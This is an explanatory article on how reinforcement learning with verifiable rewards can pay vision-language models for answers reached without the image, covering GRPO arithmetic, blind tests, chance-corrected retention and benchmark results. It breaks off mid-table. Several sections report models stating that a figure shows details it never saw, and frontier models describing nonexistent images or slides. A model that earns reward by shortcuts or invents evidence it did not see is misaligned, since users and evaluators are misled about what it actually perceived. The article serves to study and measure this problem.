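# Answering without the image: text-only shortcuts in reinforcement learning for visual reasoning

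## How vision-language models are trained to reason, and what answering without the image means

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, such as charts, geometry diagrams, medical scans and photographs. Many companies and research groups now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train these models to reason through multi-step problems. In RLVR, the model attempts each question several times, a program compares each final answer with a known one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

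The program usually checks the answer without using the image. A model can therefore earn reward through a text-only shortcut, which is any way of reaching the correct answer without the image, using the question text, the answer options or prior knowledge. Scores on visual reasoning tests have risen under RLVR, but Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* that it is unclear whether the training teaches models to learn from visual information at all.

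### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text that it represents as long lists of numbers, or vectors. To give the model an image, developers have to convert the image into vectors of the same length. Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models used in many experiments on text-only shortcuts, does this in a common way. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The encoder, a neural network for images, divides the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The connecting network joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and converts the result into a single vector of the length the language model uses for text tokens. That length is 2,048 numbers in the 3B model (three billion parameters) and 3,584 in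 the 7B model. Each image token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and a picture of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 256 tokens.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that after that step, the image vectors enter the context in the same way as word vectors, and the language model attends to both as it writes its response one token at a time. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts in the successor family, plus connections that carry features from several encoder layers to matching layers of the language model.

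A prompt is still valid without the image tokens, and the language model will produce reasoning and an answer from the remaining text. Nothing in this layout requires it to give weight to the image tokens when they are present. It can also draw on what it learned from text alone. The language part of Qwen2.5-VL, for example, starts from the weights of Qwen2.5, a text-only model. Qwen2.5-VL's developers also list strong text-only ability when images are missing as a benefit of training on mixed image-and-text data.

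### Rollouts, rewards and the update

A rollout is one complete response, including the reasoning and the final answer, that the model samples for a prompt. Because the sampling is random, the same question yields different rollouts, some right and some wrong. Zhang and colleagues sample five rollouts per question, as do Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Same Reward, Different Skills*.

A verifier, usually a short program, then extracts the final answer and scores it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the simplest rule, giving a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. Some recipes also reward formatting. Ye and colleagues award half the reward for a correct answer and half for placing exactly one non-empty answer between the required tags. Neither half depends on how the model reached the answer.

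Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), turns these scores into a training signal by comparing each rollout with the others for the same question. For G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. Suppose that two of five rollouts are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. (Conventions for the standard deviation differ, as *OR Else* (2026) points out; the version that divides by four instead of five gives +1.10 and −0.73.) If only one rollout is correct, its advantage rises to +2. The textbook *Reinforcement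 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the biases of the method: questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong have a small standard deviation and so produce large advantages. If all five rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the comparison teaches nothing. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

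Every token in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. A line such as "the diagram gives AC as 6" in a correct rollout therefore becomes more likely whether the model read the 6 or made it up. To keep the model from changing too much, a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

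Zhang and colleagues extend this scheme to images with only one change, making the probability of a response depend on vision tokens as well as text tokens. Training need not change the encoder. In one set of 7B runs, Ye and colleagues froze the encoder and the connecting network, so a given picture produced the same vision tokens before and after training. Any improvement had to come from how the language model used those tokens.

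The questions come from public datasets. Geometry3K, one of the most common training sets, has about 3,000 geometry problems with diagrams, split into 2,100 for training, 300 for validation and 600 for testing. ViRL39K is an RLVR dataset with both multiple-choice and free-form questions about images. For testing, researchers often use MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems in visual settings, and MathVerse, which includes several versions of each diagram problem.

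### One problem in three versions

Whether a model can answer a question without the image depends on how much of the necessary information is in the text. For example, a question might ask for the length of the hypotenuse AB in a right triangle ABC with its right angle at C and legs AC = 6 and BC = 8.

In the stated version, the text reads: "Triangle ABC has a right angle at C. AC = 6 and BC = 8. Find AB." The diagram shows only these facts, so a model can still compute √(36 + 64) = 10 without it. A blind test, in which the evaluator removes the image or replaces it with a blank one, should not lower the model's performance on this problem.

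In the drawn version, the text is only "Triangle ABC has a right angle at C. Find AB." The side lengths, 6 and 8, appear only in the diagram. Without the diagram, the model can't calculate AB and has only a language prior, its expectation of the answer from the wording alone. This prior helps a little because textbook writers like right triangles with whole-number sides, so 5, 10 or 13 will be correct more often than a number picked at random. The model may even write that the figure shows legs of 6 and 8, though the prompt contains no figure, and answer 10.

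The third version keeps the drawn version's text and diagram but lists four options: 6, 8, 10 and 14. A random pick is now right a quarter of the time, and a model that knows how people write such questions can do better. The hypotenuse is the longest side, so 6 is an odd choice. The numbers 6, 8 and 10 form a familiar right triangle, and 14 is what a student would get by mistakenly adding the legs. The wrong options therefore reveal the diagram's numbers, and a model can infer from the text alone that the answer is 10.

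A question has visual necessity if nobody can answer it reliably without its image. The drawn version has this property, unlike the stated version. Adding the list of options weakens visual necessity even though the picture stays the same, so one cannot judge it from the image alone.

The options in real tests give away the answer in the same way. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a biology question that asks for the five stages of a bacteriophage infection as labelled in a figure. Each option lists the stages in some order, and only one order makes biological sense. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, output a statement that it could not see the figure and chose the correct option from general knowledge.

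*MathVerse* (2024) applies the idea of moving information between text and image to a whole benchmark. It has six versions of each problem and 15,672 test instances. The text-dominant version has the most wording; the text-only version is the same but without the diagram; the vision-dominant version moves the essential measurements from the text to the figure; and the vision-only version puts the question itself on the diagram. The choice of version greatly affects how well a model answers without the image. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B blank images, its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 50.5% on text-dominant problems and from 45.8% to 23.9% on vision-dominant ones.

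### Earlier work on language priors

Researchers found text-only shortcuts well before anyone trained vision-language models with reinforcement learning. The first large case was in visual question answering (VQA), a task in which a model answers short questions about photographs. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) measured how predictable the answers were in the task's main dataset, also called VQA. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower, for example, in a picture without one.

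Goyal and colleagues balanced the data question by question, because even if all answers had been equally common across the dataset, the opening words of a question would still have predicted its answer. They showed workers 24 similar images and asked them to pick one for which the same question made sense but had a different answer. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, trained on the old data, dropped from 60.4% accuracy on the old test images to 54.2% on the balanced ones, and a model that saw only the question dropped from 48.2% to 41.4%. The question-only model could still reach 41% partly because a guess made without the image can be right for one image of each pair, and partly because workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions.

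Even in the balanced data, the training and test sets shared their common answers, so memorizing those answers still raised a model's score. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) removed this advantage by reshuffling the data into VQA-CP, for "changing priors", in which each type of question has different common answers in training and test. For "What color" questions, white and red are frequent answers in the training set, while black is the most frequent in the test set. On the first edition of the dataset, the question-only model fell from 48.2% to 20.2%. The challenge winner, which did receive the images, fell almost as far, from 61.0% to 34.4%, which suggests that having the image did little to stop it from relying on the answers common in training.

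Earlier visual question answering (VQA) models learned their priors from the VQA training data. A vision-language model built on a large language model inherits many more from that language model, and reshuffling one dataset doesn't remove them. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the MMStar benchmark, reports that the language model GeminiPro scored 42.9% without any images on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. Random choice scores 22.1%. Some benchmark questions needed only general knowledge ("What is the capital of Nebraska?"), and others contained their own answer ("What is the shape of the round dirt circle?").

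The same study attributes some correct answers without images to leakage rather than easy questions, meaning that test questions had entered the training data and the model remembered the answers. The vision-language model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images and only 44.8% with them, while the text model inside it scored 25.7%. The extra 18 points without images came with the multimodal training. A model can recall an answer even when the question requires its image, so a correct answer without the image does not by itself prove that the question was flawed.

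MMStar addresses this problem with 1,500 questions that human reviewers selected because they depend on the image. Yue and colleagues instead revised MMMU. They gave its questions to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropped every question that at least three of the four usually got right. They then raised the number of options from four to ten, and GPT-4o's score fell from 64.7% to 54.0%. Yue and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign that longer lists of options keep models from succeeding by guessing. This is partly right, but some of the drop occurs because random guesses are less often correct. Their accuracy falls from 24.9% to 12.8%, so a model that has to guess on some questions loses points even if it never used a shortcut.

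### Three claims about a trained model

All of this work examined finished models and asked whether their answers depended on the picture. With reinforcement learning there is also a before and an after, and it becomes easy to run three different claims together:

1. Accuracy rose. The model answers more test questions correctly than it did before training, with the images in place.
2. The model uses the image at test. Its answers get worse when someone removes the image, or change as they should when someone alters it.
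3. The model learned from the training images. The same training with the images hidden would not have produced the same improvement.

Ye and colleagues insist on separating these claims, and each needs its own comparison. Testing the model before and after training settles the first. A blind test provides evidence about the second. The third requires blind training, a matched run of reinforcement learning in which the researchers remove or blank the training images and then usually test the resulting model with real ones.

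The first claim can hold without the second, because a model that gets better at the stated version of the triangle problem scores higher without needing the diagram. The second can also hold without the third. For example, a model might already be able to read 6 and 8 off the drawn triangle but often leave out the square root and answer 100. Training it on stated problems with every diagram hidden then teaches it to finish the calculation. Given a drawn problem with its diagram, it now reads 6 and 8 and answers 10, so its accuracy has gone up. It fails when the diagram is removed, which shows that it uses the image, but it learned nothing from training images because it was shown none.

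Ye and colleagues found this pattern in a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K for 100 steps with a grey canvas in place of every image. Its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 30.0% on tests with the real diagrams, but only from 9% to about 10% on tests with grey canvases. Almost all of the improvement therefore depended on having the image at test time, even though the model saw no diagrams during this training. A matched run trained with the real images reached 41.3%, so training without images produced about half of the gain that a before-and-after comparison would attribute to learning from diagrams.

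## Why a correctness reward can pay for answers made without the image

In most RLVR recipes the image is part of the question but plays no part in the marking. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) writes out the standard arrangement for multimodal training. The model receives an image v and a question q, and produces some reasoning z followed by a final answer a. The verifier compares a with the known answer a*, and the reward is

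$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ matches } a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Neither v nor z appears in this formula, so every response with a matching answer earns the same reward, whether the answer came from the relevant part of the image, a language prior, a bias in the dataset or a guess. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) calls this a "perception credit assignment problem".

Training can still change how the model handles images, because the gradient (the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters) passes through the computations that process the image as well as those that produce the reasoning. But as *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) points out, the credit they all receive depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

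### One group of five

In the drawn version of the triangle problem, the legs of 6 and 8 appear only in the diagram, and the correct answer is 10. If the model samples five rollouts and only one ends in 10, the mean reward is 0.2 and the population standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct rollout has an advantage of +2 and each wrong one has −0.5. The correct rollout gets +2 whether the model read the legs off the diagram or assumed them, so training makes whichever it did more likely.

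Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive exactly what such a group contributes to the update, leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty. If k of G rollouts are correct, the contribution is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here s̄₊ is the average direction that would make the correct rollouts more likely, and s̄₋ is the same for the wrong ones. The update therefore moves the model towards whatever distinguishes its correct rollouts from its wrong ones, by an amount proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. This can discourage the model from using the image. For example, if the only correct rollout assumed a 6-8-10 triangle and the other four misread the diagram, the update favours assuming the side lengths over reading them from the diagram.

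Some evidence suggests that models absorb false statements from rewarded rollouts, though it comes from text-only models. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six models on factual questions with GRPO and collected false statements from the reasoning in correct rollouts. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and checked how often later versions of the model chose the falsehood. That rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements the models made about questions outside the training set. It rose almost as much for statements that the model had retracted in the same rollout as for the others. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, where correct rollouts are rare and so have the largest advantages.

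The two sets of statements differ both in the reward and in whether the model trained on the question, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward. Choosing a falsehood from a list is also easier than producing it unprompted. Still, the result makes it plausible that a model could get into the habit of writing lines such as "the figure shows legs of 6 and 8" after a few lucky answers.

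### How often a group carries any signal

A text-only shortcut can only earn a positive advantage in a group that contains both right and wrong answers. If each rollout is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of such a mixed group is

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The subtracted terms are the probability that all G answers are right and the probability that all G are wrong. The table shows the formula's value for groups of five, along with the average value of Bay and Yearick's σ, counting unanimous groups as zero.

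| Chance that one rollout is correct | Chance of a mixed group | Average σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 (guessing among four options) | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

A model that guesses evenly among four options gets a mixed group about three times in four. On a corpus that Ye and colleagues built to require images, the average success rate without them is 0.003. There, about one group in 67 is mixed, and the average σ is more than fifty times smaller than for four-option guessing. When p is this small, the chance of a mixed group is close to G × p, so doubling the number of rollouts, G, roughly doubles the chance that a lucky answer earns credit.

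Ye and colleagues also counted the mixed groups at the first step of training on their corpus. For questions that ask for a coordinate, 58–67% of groups were mixed with the real image, but only 2–5% were when a grey canvas replaced it. This contrast is desirable when the goal is to teach vision, because it means that almost all the opportunities to earn credit for correctness depend on the image.

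The same formula also limits how hard the questions can be. If the model fails nearly every time even with the image, its groups are unanimous again and training does not reinforce reading the image. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore recommends questions of medium difficulty. It calculates that at least 83.2% of groups are mixed when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, which corresponds to eight rollouts per group. Unanimous groups are common in ordinary training too. Bay and Yearick estimate that they make up 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 text problems.

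Three qualifications apply to these numbers:

- The formula needs the success rate on each question, and an average over the dataset can mislead. A model that always picks option B is right on about a quarter of four-option questions, but all its rollouts agree, so it never produces a mixed group.
- A reward for formatting can create differences even when every answer is wrong. At the first step of Ye and colleagues' grey-canvas runs, 61–64% of the groups on coordinate questions had nonzero advantages, mostly because some rollouts followed the required format and others did not. This source of signal had nearly gone by step 30, when almost every rollout was in the right format.
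- The silence of unanimous groups is a feature of GRPO's comparison within the group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every correct rollout +1 and every wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group did. Under that rule, five correct answers from the text alone would all gain probability, where GRPO would leave them as they were.

### When guessing has a direction

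A mixed group produces an update, but successive updates may cancel out. Suppose the four options are in random order and nothing in the text hints at the right one. A model that guesses evenly gets a positive advantage whenever it guesses right, but the letter that was correct on one question is no more likely to be correct on the next. Over many questions each letter gains as much as it loses, so the updates have no expected direction. (If the model favours some letters, dividing by the standard deviation slightly pushes it towards the letters it picks less often, regardless of the question.) Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove a similar result for a reward decided by a coin flip, where the advantages are symmetric around zero and so average zero.

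Such noise may still change a model. Chen and colleagues show that GRPO's clipping rule makes outputs less varied under random rewards. Accuracy sometimes rises too, and researchers disagree about why. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds that Qwen models trained with uninformative rewards became better at retrieving memorized answers to leaked test questions, while Llama and OLMo models did not. Chen and colleagues report gains in a Llama model too, and argue that leakage cannot fully explain the gains. All of this work is on text-only mathematics.

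A correctness reward can reinforce the use of a text cue because the cue works on more than one question. In the triangle problem with options 6, 8, 10 and 14, the wrong options reveal the legs. Suppose that across many such problems, rollouts that exploit the options are right 60% of the time, rollouts that guess are right 25%, and the model produces equal numbers of each. The average success rate is 42.5% and the standard deviation is about 0.49. In a large group, a rollout that exploits the options then has an average advantage of (0.60 − 0.425)/0.49, or about +0.35, and a guessing rollout has about −0.35. These averages keep the same sign across problems, so the updates add up and the model learns to exploit the options.

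Even when the text contains no cue to the answer, the model can learn to answer without the image if questions repeat during training. Although the correct letter is random across questions, it stays the same when a question returns in a later epoch (a pass through the training set). The same letter is rewarded again, and the model can learn to associate it with the question's wording. This doesn't help on new test questions, and it can also keep the model from learning to use the image. Once all five rollouts recall the answer, they receive the same reward, so that question provides no further training signal for using its image.

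It is uncertain how much models memorize answers during RLVR. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found near-perfect memorization after 16 epochs, whether the training set had 200 examples or 3,200. But supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on the target text, whereas RLVR can only reinforce an answer the model has already sampled. A survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), cites earlier work that found minimal evidence of models memorizing their reinforcement-learning data. Zhang and colleagues trained models for 15 episodes with corrupted inputs, such as blank images, and then tested them on the training questions with the same corruption. Memorized answers should have helped on this test, but these models had no clear advantage over normally trained ones.

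### Necessary for one question, unnecessary for the dataset

A model can learn a text-only shortcut even from a dataset in which every question needs its image. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by distinguishing "instance-level vision necessity" from "distribution-level learnability". Even if each problem lacks enough information without its image, a large collection of such problems still has regularities that a model can learn. According to the paper, these regularities may remain in the text, the options, formula templates, answer ranges and the style of the task.

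If a thousand triangle problems have their diagrams hidden, nobody can work out the hypotenuse in any of them. But if the answer to a hundred of them is 10, a model that learns to answer 10 is right 10% of the time. If each rollout has the same 10% chance of being correct, 41% of groups of five rollouts contain both correct and incorrect answers. Similarly, "tennis" was often the correct answer to the sport questions in the old VQA data.

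Some regularities help mainly once the model can see the image. All thousand problems call for the Pythagorean theorem, which is clear from the wording alone. Occasional lucky answers can therefore reinforce the right method even though the rollout's leg lengths are invented, and the model can later apply that method to real diagrams. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that, in their own runs, a small portion of the rewarded rollouts with hallucinated content contained correct textual reasoning, and that rewarding them encouraged effective reasoning.

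Xiang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to select about 8,000 physics problems that need their images, but accuracy still rose when they trained with every image blacked out. They call this a credit-assignment failure of training on outcomes alone. A filter that judges problems one at a time can remove those that a model can answer from the text, but it does not remove patterns that appear only across the whole dataset.

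### When the same reward favours the image

A reward that checks only the final answer also reinforces correct reading of the image. If reading the image produces correct answers more often than guessing does, the reward should reinforce it more often, so a model will not necessarily come to rely on shortcuts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a formal version of this argument for text-only models. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, and c the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

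$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

As long as α is greater than β, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and becomes more common, even though the verifier never checks it. Wen and colleagues support this with an experiment in which an attempt counted as a success only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This is compatible with Atmakuru and Goyal's finding, since sound reasoning can become more common overall while training also reinforces particular false statements in rewarded rollouts.

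The proof assumes that α is greater than β. This is reasonable when they are the success rates of sound and unsound reasoning, but less safe when they are the success rates of reading the image and relying on the text. Suppose half of a model's rollouts read the diagram and half exploit the answer options, and exploiting the options gives the right answer 60% of the time. If reading the diagram gives the right answer 90% of the time, it has an average advantage of about +0.35 and training favours it. If the model often misreads diagrams and reading gives the right answer only 50% of the time, reading has an average advantage of about −0.10, and the same reward trains the model to read diagrams less often. On the stated version of the triangle problem, where the text contains all the necessary information, both routes may succeed equally often, in which case the reward favours neither. Sound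 reasoning in Wen and colleagues' sense would include solving that problem without looking at the diagram.

The starting mix of routes also matters. Suppose the success rates are still 90% and 60%, as in the favourable case, but only 5% of rollouts read the diagram. Those rollouts have a larger average advantage than before, about +0.59, but their combined weight (their share of rollouts times their average advantage) falls from 0.17 to 0.03 because there are so few of them. A model that rarely reads the diagram would be slow to learn to use it, and in the meantime training may improve the text-based route enough to close the gap. Whether a correctness reward teaches a model to use the image depends on how often each route succeeds on the training questions and how often the model already takes each route, and neither can be derived from the reward.

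## Tests that remove the image

Blind tests are easy to run and work on any benchmark, but their results depend on how the evaluator removes the image and how often the model would be right by chance.

### Ways to remove an image

The simplest method is to give the model only the text of the prompt. Some models then reply that they can't see a figure. The scoring program marks this reply wrong even if the text contains everything needed to answer, so refusals make the text look less informative than it is.

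Replacing the image with a black or grey canvas keeps the prompt in its usual form, with image tokens in the usual position. But the model can still base its answer on the canvas. If the question is whether a photograph contains a dog, "no" is the right answer for a grey rectangle, and it will match the answer key whenever the original photograph had no dog. Models may also have been trained on few blank images, in which case some of the drop in accuracy comes from the unusual input rather than the missing information.

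How the image is removed can change the conclusion. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K with grey canvases in place of the diagrams and with no image at all. The untrained model answered 9.0% of the questions correctly with grey canvases and 6.8% with no image. After reinforcement learning with real diagrams, it answered 10.9% and 10.4% correctly. Training therefore improved accuracy by 1.9 points with grey canvases and by 3.6 points with no image.

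Some tests remove only part of the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted random image tokens before they reached the language model, then tested the models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4B Qwen3 model by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with 25% of the tokens deleted than with all of them.

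All seven models in the study fell to near chance when they received no image, so the small loss of accuracy after tokens are deleted does not show that the models hardly need the photograph. The loss is small partly because the vision encoder lets patches exchange information before the deletion, so the surviving tokens can carry content from the deleted ones, a caveat Lan and colleagues raise themselves. They also blacked out parts of the picture before it reached the encoder, and accuracy still fell little for the amount of picture lost. A fraction of a photograph is often enough to tell whether it contains a dog. Partial removal therefore measures how much of the image a question needs, not whether the text alone is enough.

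The method of removing the image also affects how often a model answers "unknown" rather than guessing. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" to the possible answers, Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it with no image, chose it 5% of the time with three quarters of the image blacked out, and chose it 81% of the time with heavy noise covering the image. The figures for Gemma-3-12B were 0%, 9% and 78%. Blind scores from noisy images and from missing images can therefore differ a great deal, even when neither input gives the model any useful visual information.

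### Correcting for chance

A blind accuracy of 40% means little without the accuracy that the same model reaches with images. Naive blind retention divides one by the other:

$$\rho_{\text{naive}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}}}{a_{\text{image}}}$$

This ratio gives credit for luck. A model that scores 90% on yes-or-no questions with images and flips a coin without them has a naive retention of 0.56, although it got nothing from the text. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the chance level c from both scores:

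$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

For a multiple-choice test, c is the average of 1/k over the questions, where k is the number of options. For free-form answers, c is zero. The coin-flipping model now has a retention of 0. The table gives some results for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Benchmark and format | With image | Blind | Chance | Naive retention | Corrected retention |
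|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK, multiple choice | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MathVerse, free-form | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| MathVista, multiple choice | 0.725 | 0.512 | 0.332 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MathVista, free-form | 0.504 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| MMStar, multiple choice | 0.554 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

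The model can get most of its above-chance accuracy on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse from the wording and the options alone, but not on BLINK, a test of visual perception. The naive measure is similar for the two, at 0.83 for BLINK and 0.85 for MathVerse, but it includes correct guesses. Many BLINK questions have only two or three options, so random guessing would score 37.7%. The model beats chance on BLINK by 11.6 points with images and 3.2 without, a retention of 0.27 when calculated from the unrounded scores. On MathVerse it beats chance by 20.5 points with images and 13.4 without, a retention of 0.66. The 95% intervals, 0.09 to 0.45 for BLINK and 0.57 to 0.74 for MathVerse, do not overlap.

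Retention on MMStar is about zero, as its designers intended. On both MathVerse and MathVista, retention is about twice as high for multiple-choice questions as for free-form ones. The two formats contain different questions, however, so the answer options may not explain the whole difference.

The correction depends on using the right chance level. HallusionBench has yes-or-no questions that don't list the answers as options. Treating these questions as free-form, with a chance level of zero, gives the model a retention of 0.79. Treating them as two-way choices, with a chance level of one half, gives −0.26, because the blind accuracy of 47.5% is below chance. The second figure is surely closer to the truth, but an automatic rule that looks for listed options would produce the first.

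Corrected retention also becomes useless when a model barely beats chance with images, because the denominator is then close to zero. On one sample of multiple-choice questions, InternVL3-9B scored 2.6 points above chance with images, and its ratio was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5. The formula also assumes that a model with no information picks each option equally often. A model that refuses to answer scores below chance, while one that always picks the most common option can score above it without reading the question.

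### Before and after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning taught models to rely on text instead of images, a trained model's score should fall less than its untrained version's when the images are removed. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the images with blank ones in four benchmarks. These were MathVista, MathVerse, We-Math and MathVision, which uses problems from mathematics competitions. They had trained both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on Geometry3K, using the real diagrams. The table shows average scores over the four benchmarks, in per cent, and naive retention calculated from those averages.

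| Model | Real images | Blank images | Drop | Naive retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 39.72 | 23.82 | 15.90 | 0.60 |
| 3B after training | 44.74 | 26.12 | 18.62 | 0.58 |
| 7B before training | 50.89 | 29.20 | 21.69 | 0.57 |
| 7B after training | 53.52 | 30.68 | 22.84 | 0.57 |

After reinforcement learning, accuracy rose with and without images, the drop from blanking the images became slightly larger, and retention hardly changed. These results therefore do not show that training made the models rely less on the images in these benchmarks. Correcting for chance would make little difference to this comparison, because the chance level is the same before and after training. If it were 15%, for example, corrected retention would go from 0.40 before training to 0.41 after for the 7B model, and from 0.36 to 0.37 for the 3B model.

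After Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model with real diagrams, it clearly depended more on the images in the Geometry3K test set. Its naive retention with grey canvases fell from 0.51 to 0.26.

The average rise in the "visual reasoning" score is only two or three points, so better text reasoning, such as improved arithmetic or algebra, could still account for much of it. The 7B model gained 2.63 points with images and 1.48 without them, so it also became better at answering from the text alone. But the two gains may come from different questions, so one can't conclude that 1.48 of the 2.63 points had nothing to do with images.

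Before training, the 3B model scored slightly lower on MathVision with images (18.19%) than without them (18.91%). The difference is 22 questions out of 3,040, about one standard error for a single score at this level, so chance could easily have produced it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures in hard competition problems can distract a small model. After training, the same model scored 1.91 points lower without images than with them.

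For a finer comparison, the table gives the 7B model's accuracy, in per cent, on four of MathVerse's versions, ordered from most text to least.

| MathVerse version | Before: real image | Before: blank | After: real image | After: blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 54.82 | 50.51 | 59.77 | 52.28 |
| Text-lite | 48.73 | 28.17 | 50.63 | 30.58 |
| Vision-intensive | 45.94 | 20.05 | 46.70 | 21.57 |
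| Vision-dominant | 45.81 | 23.86 | 47.46 | 24.49 |

Before training, blanking the diagrams did little harm only on the text-dominant problems. Training raised accuracy with the diagrams by 4.95 points on the text-dominant version, compared with 0.76 to 1.90 points on the others. One would expect this if training on geometry mainly improved the steps after the model has the measurements.

Yet only 1.77 of the 4.95 points remained when the diagrams were blank. Even on problems whose text contains nearly all the information needed, the trained model used the diagram more than the untrained one did, or at least lost more points without it. The results on this split therefore don't support the idea that training taught this model to ignore diagrams.

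### Frontier models without images

The models in these experiments are small, but in *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran blind tests on commercial systems that were at or near the frontier at the time. They first wrote 200 questions that only make sense with an image, such as a request to read a licence plate, and sent them without one. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, every model tested did neither in more than 60% of its replies. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas plate number. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised this rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

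Asadi and colleagues call this behaviour a "mirage". It affects blind test scores because a model that invents an image will then answer the question, whereas a more careful model would refuse and lose the mark. A high blind score can therefore partly reflect how readily the model answers.

They next tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three general and three medical, using the same prompts with and without the images or video frames. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% on individual benchmarks, measured as naive retention. Retention was highest on the medical benchmarks, but one of them, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, on which even random guessing would give high retention.

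The study reports how many questions each of three models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks, so these scores can be corrected for guessing. The correction in the table is based on the assumption of even guessing among four options on MMMU-Pro and five on the two medical tests, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Naive retention | Corrected retention |
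|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
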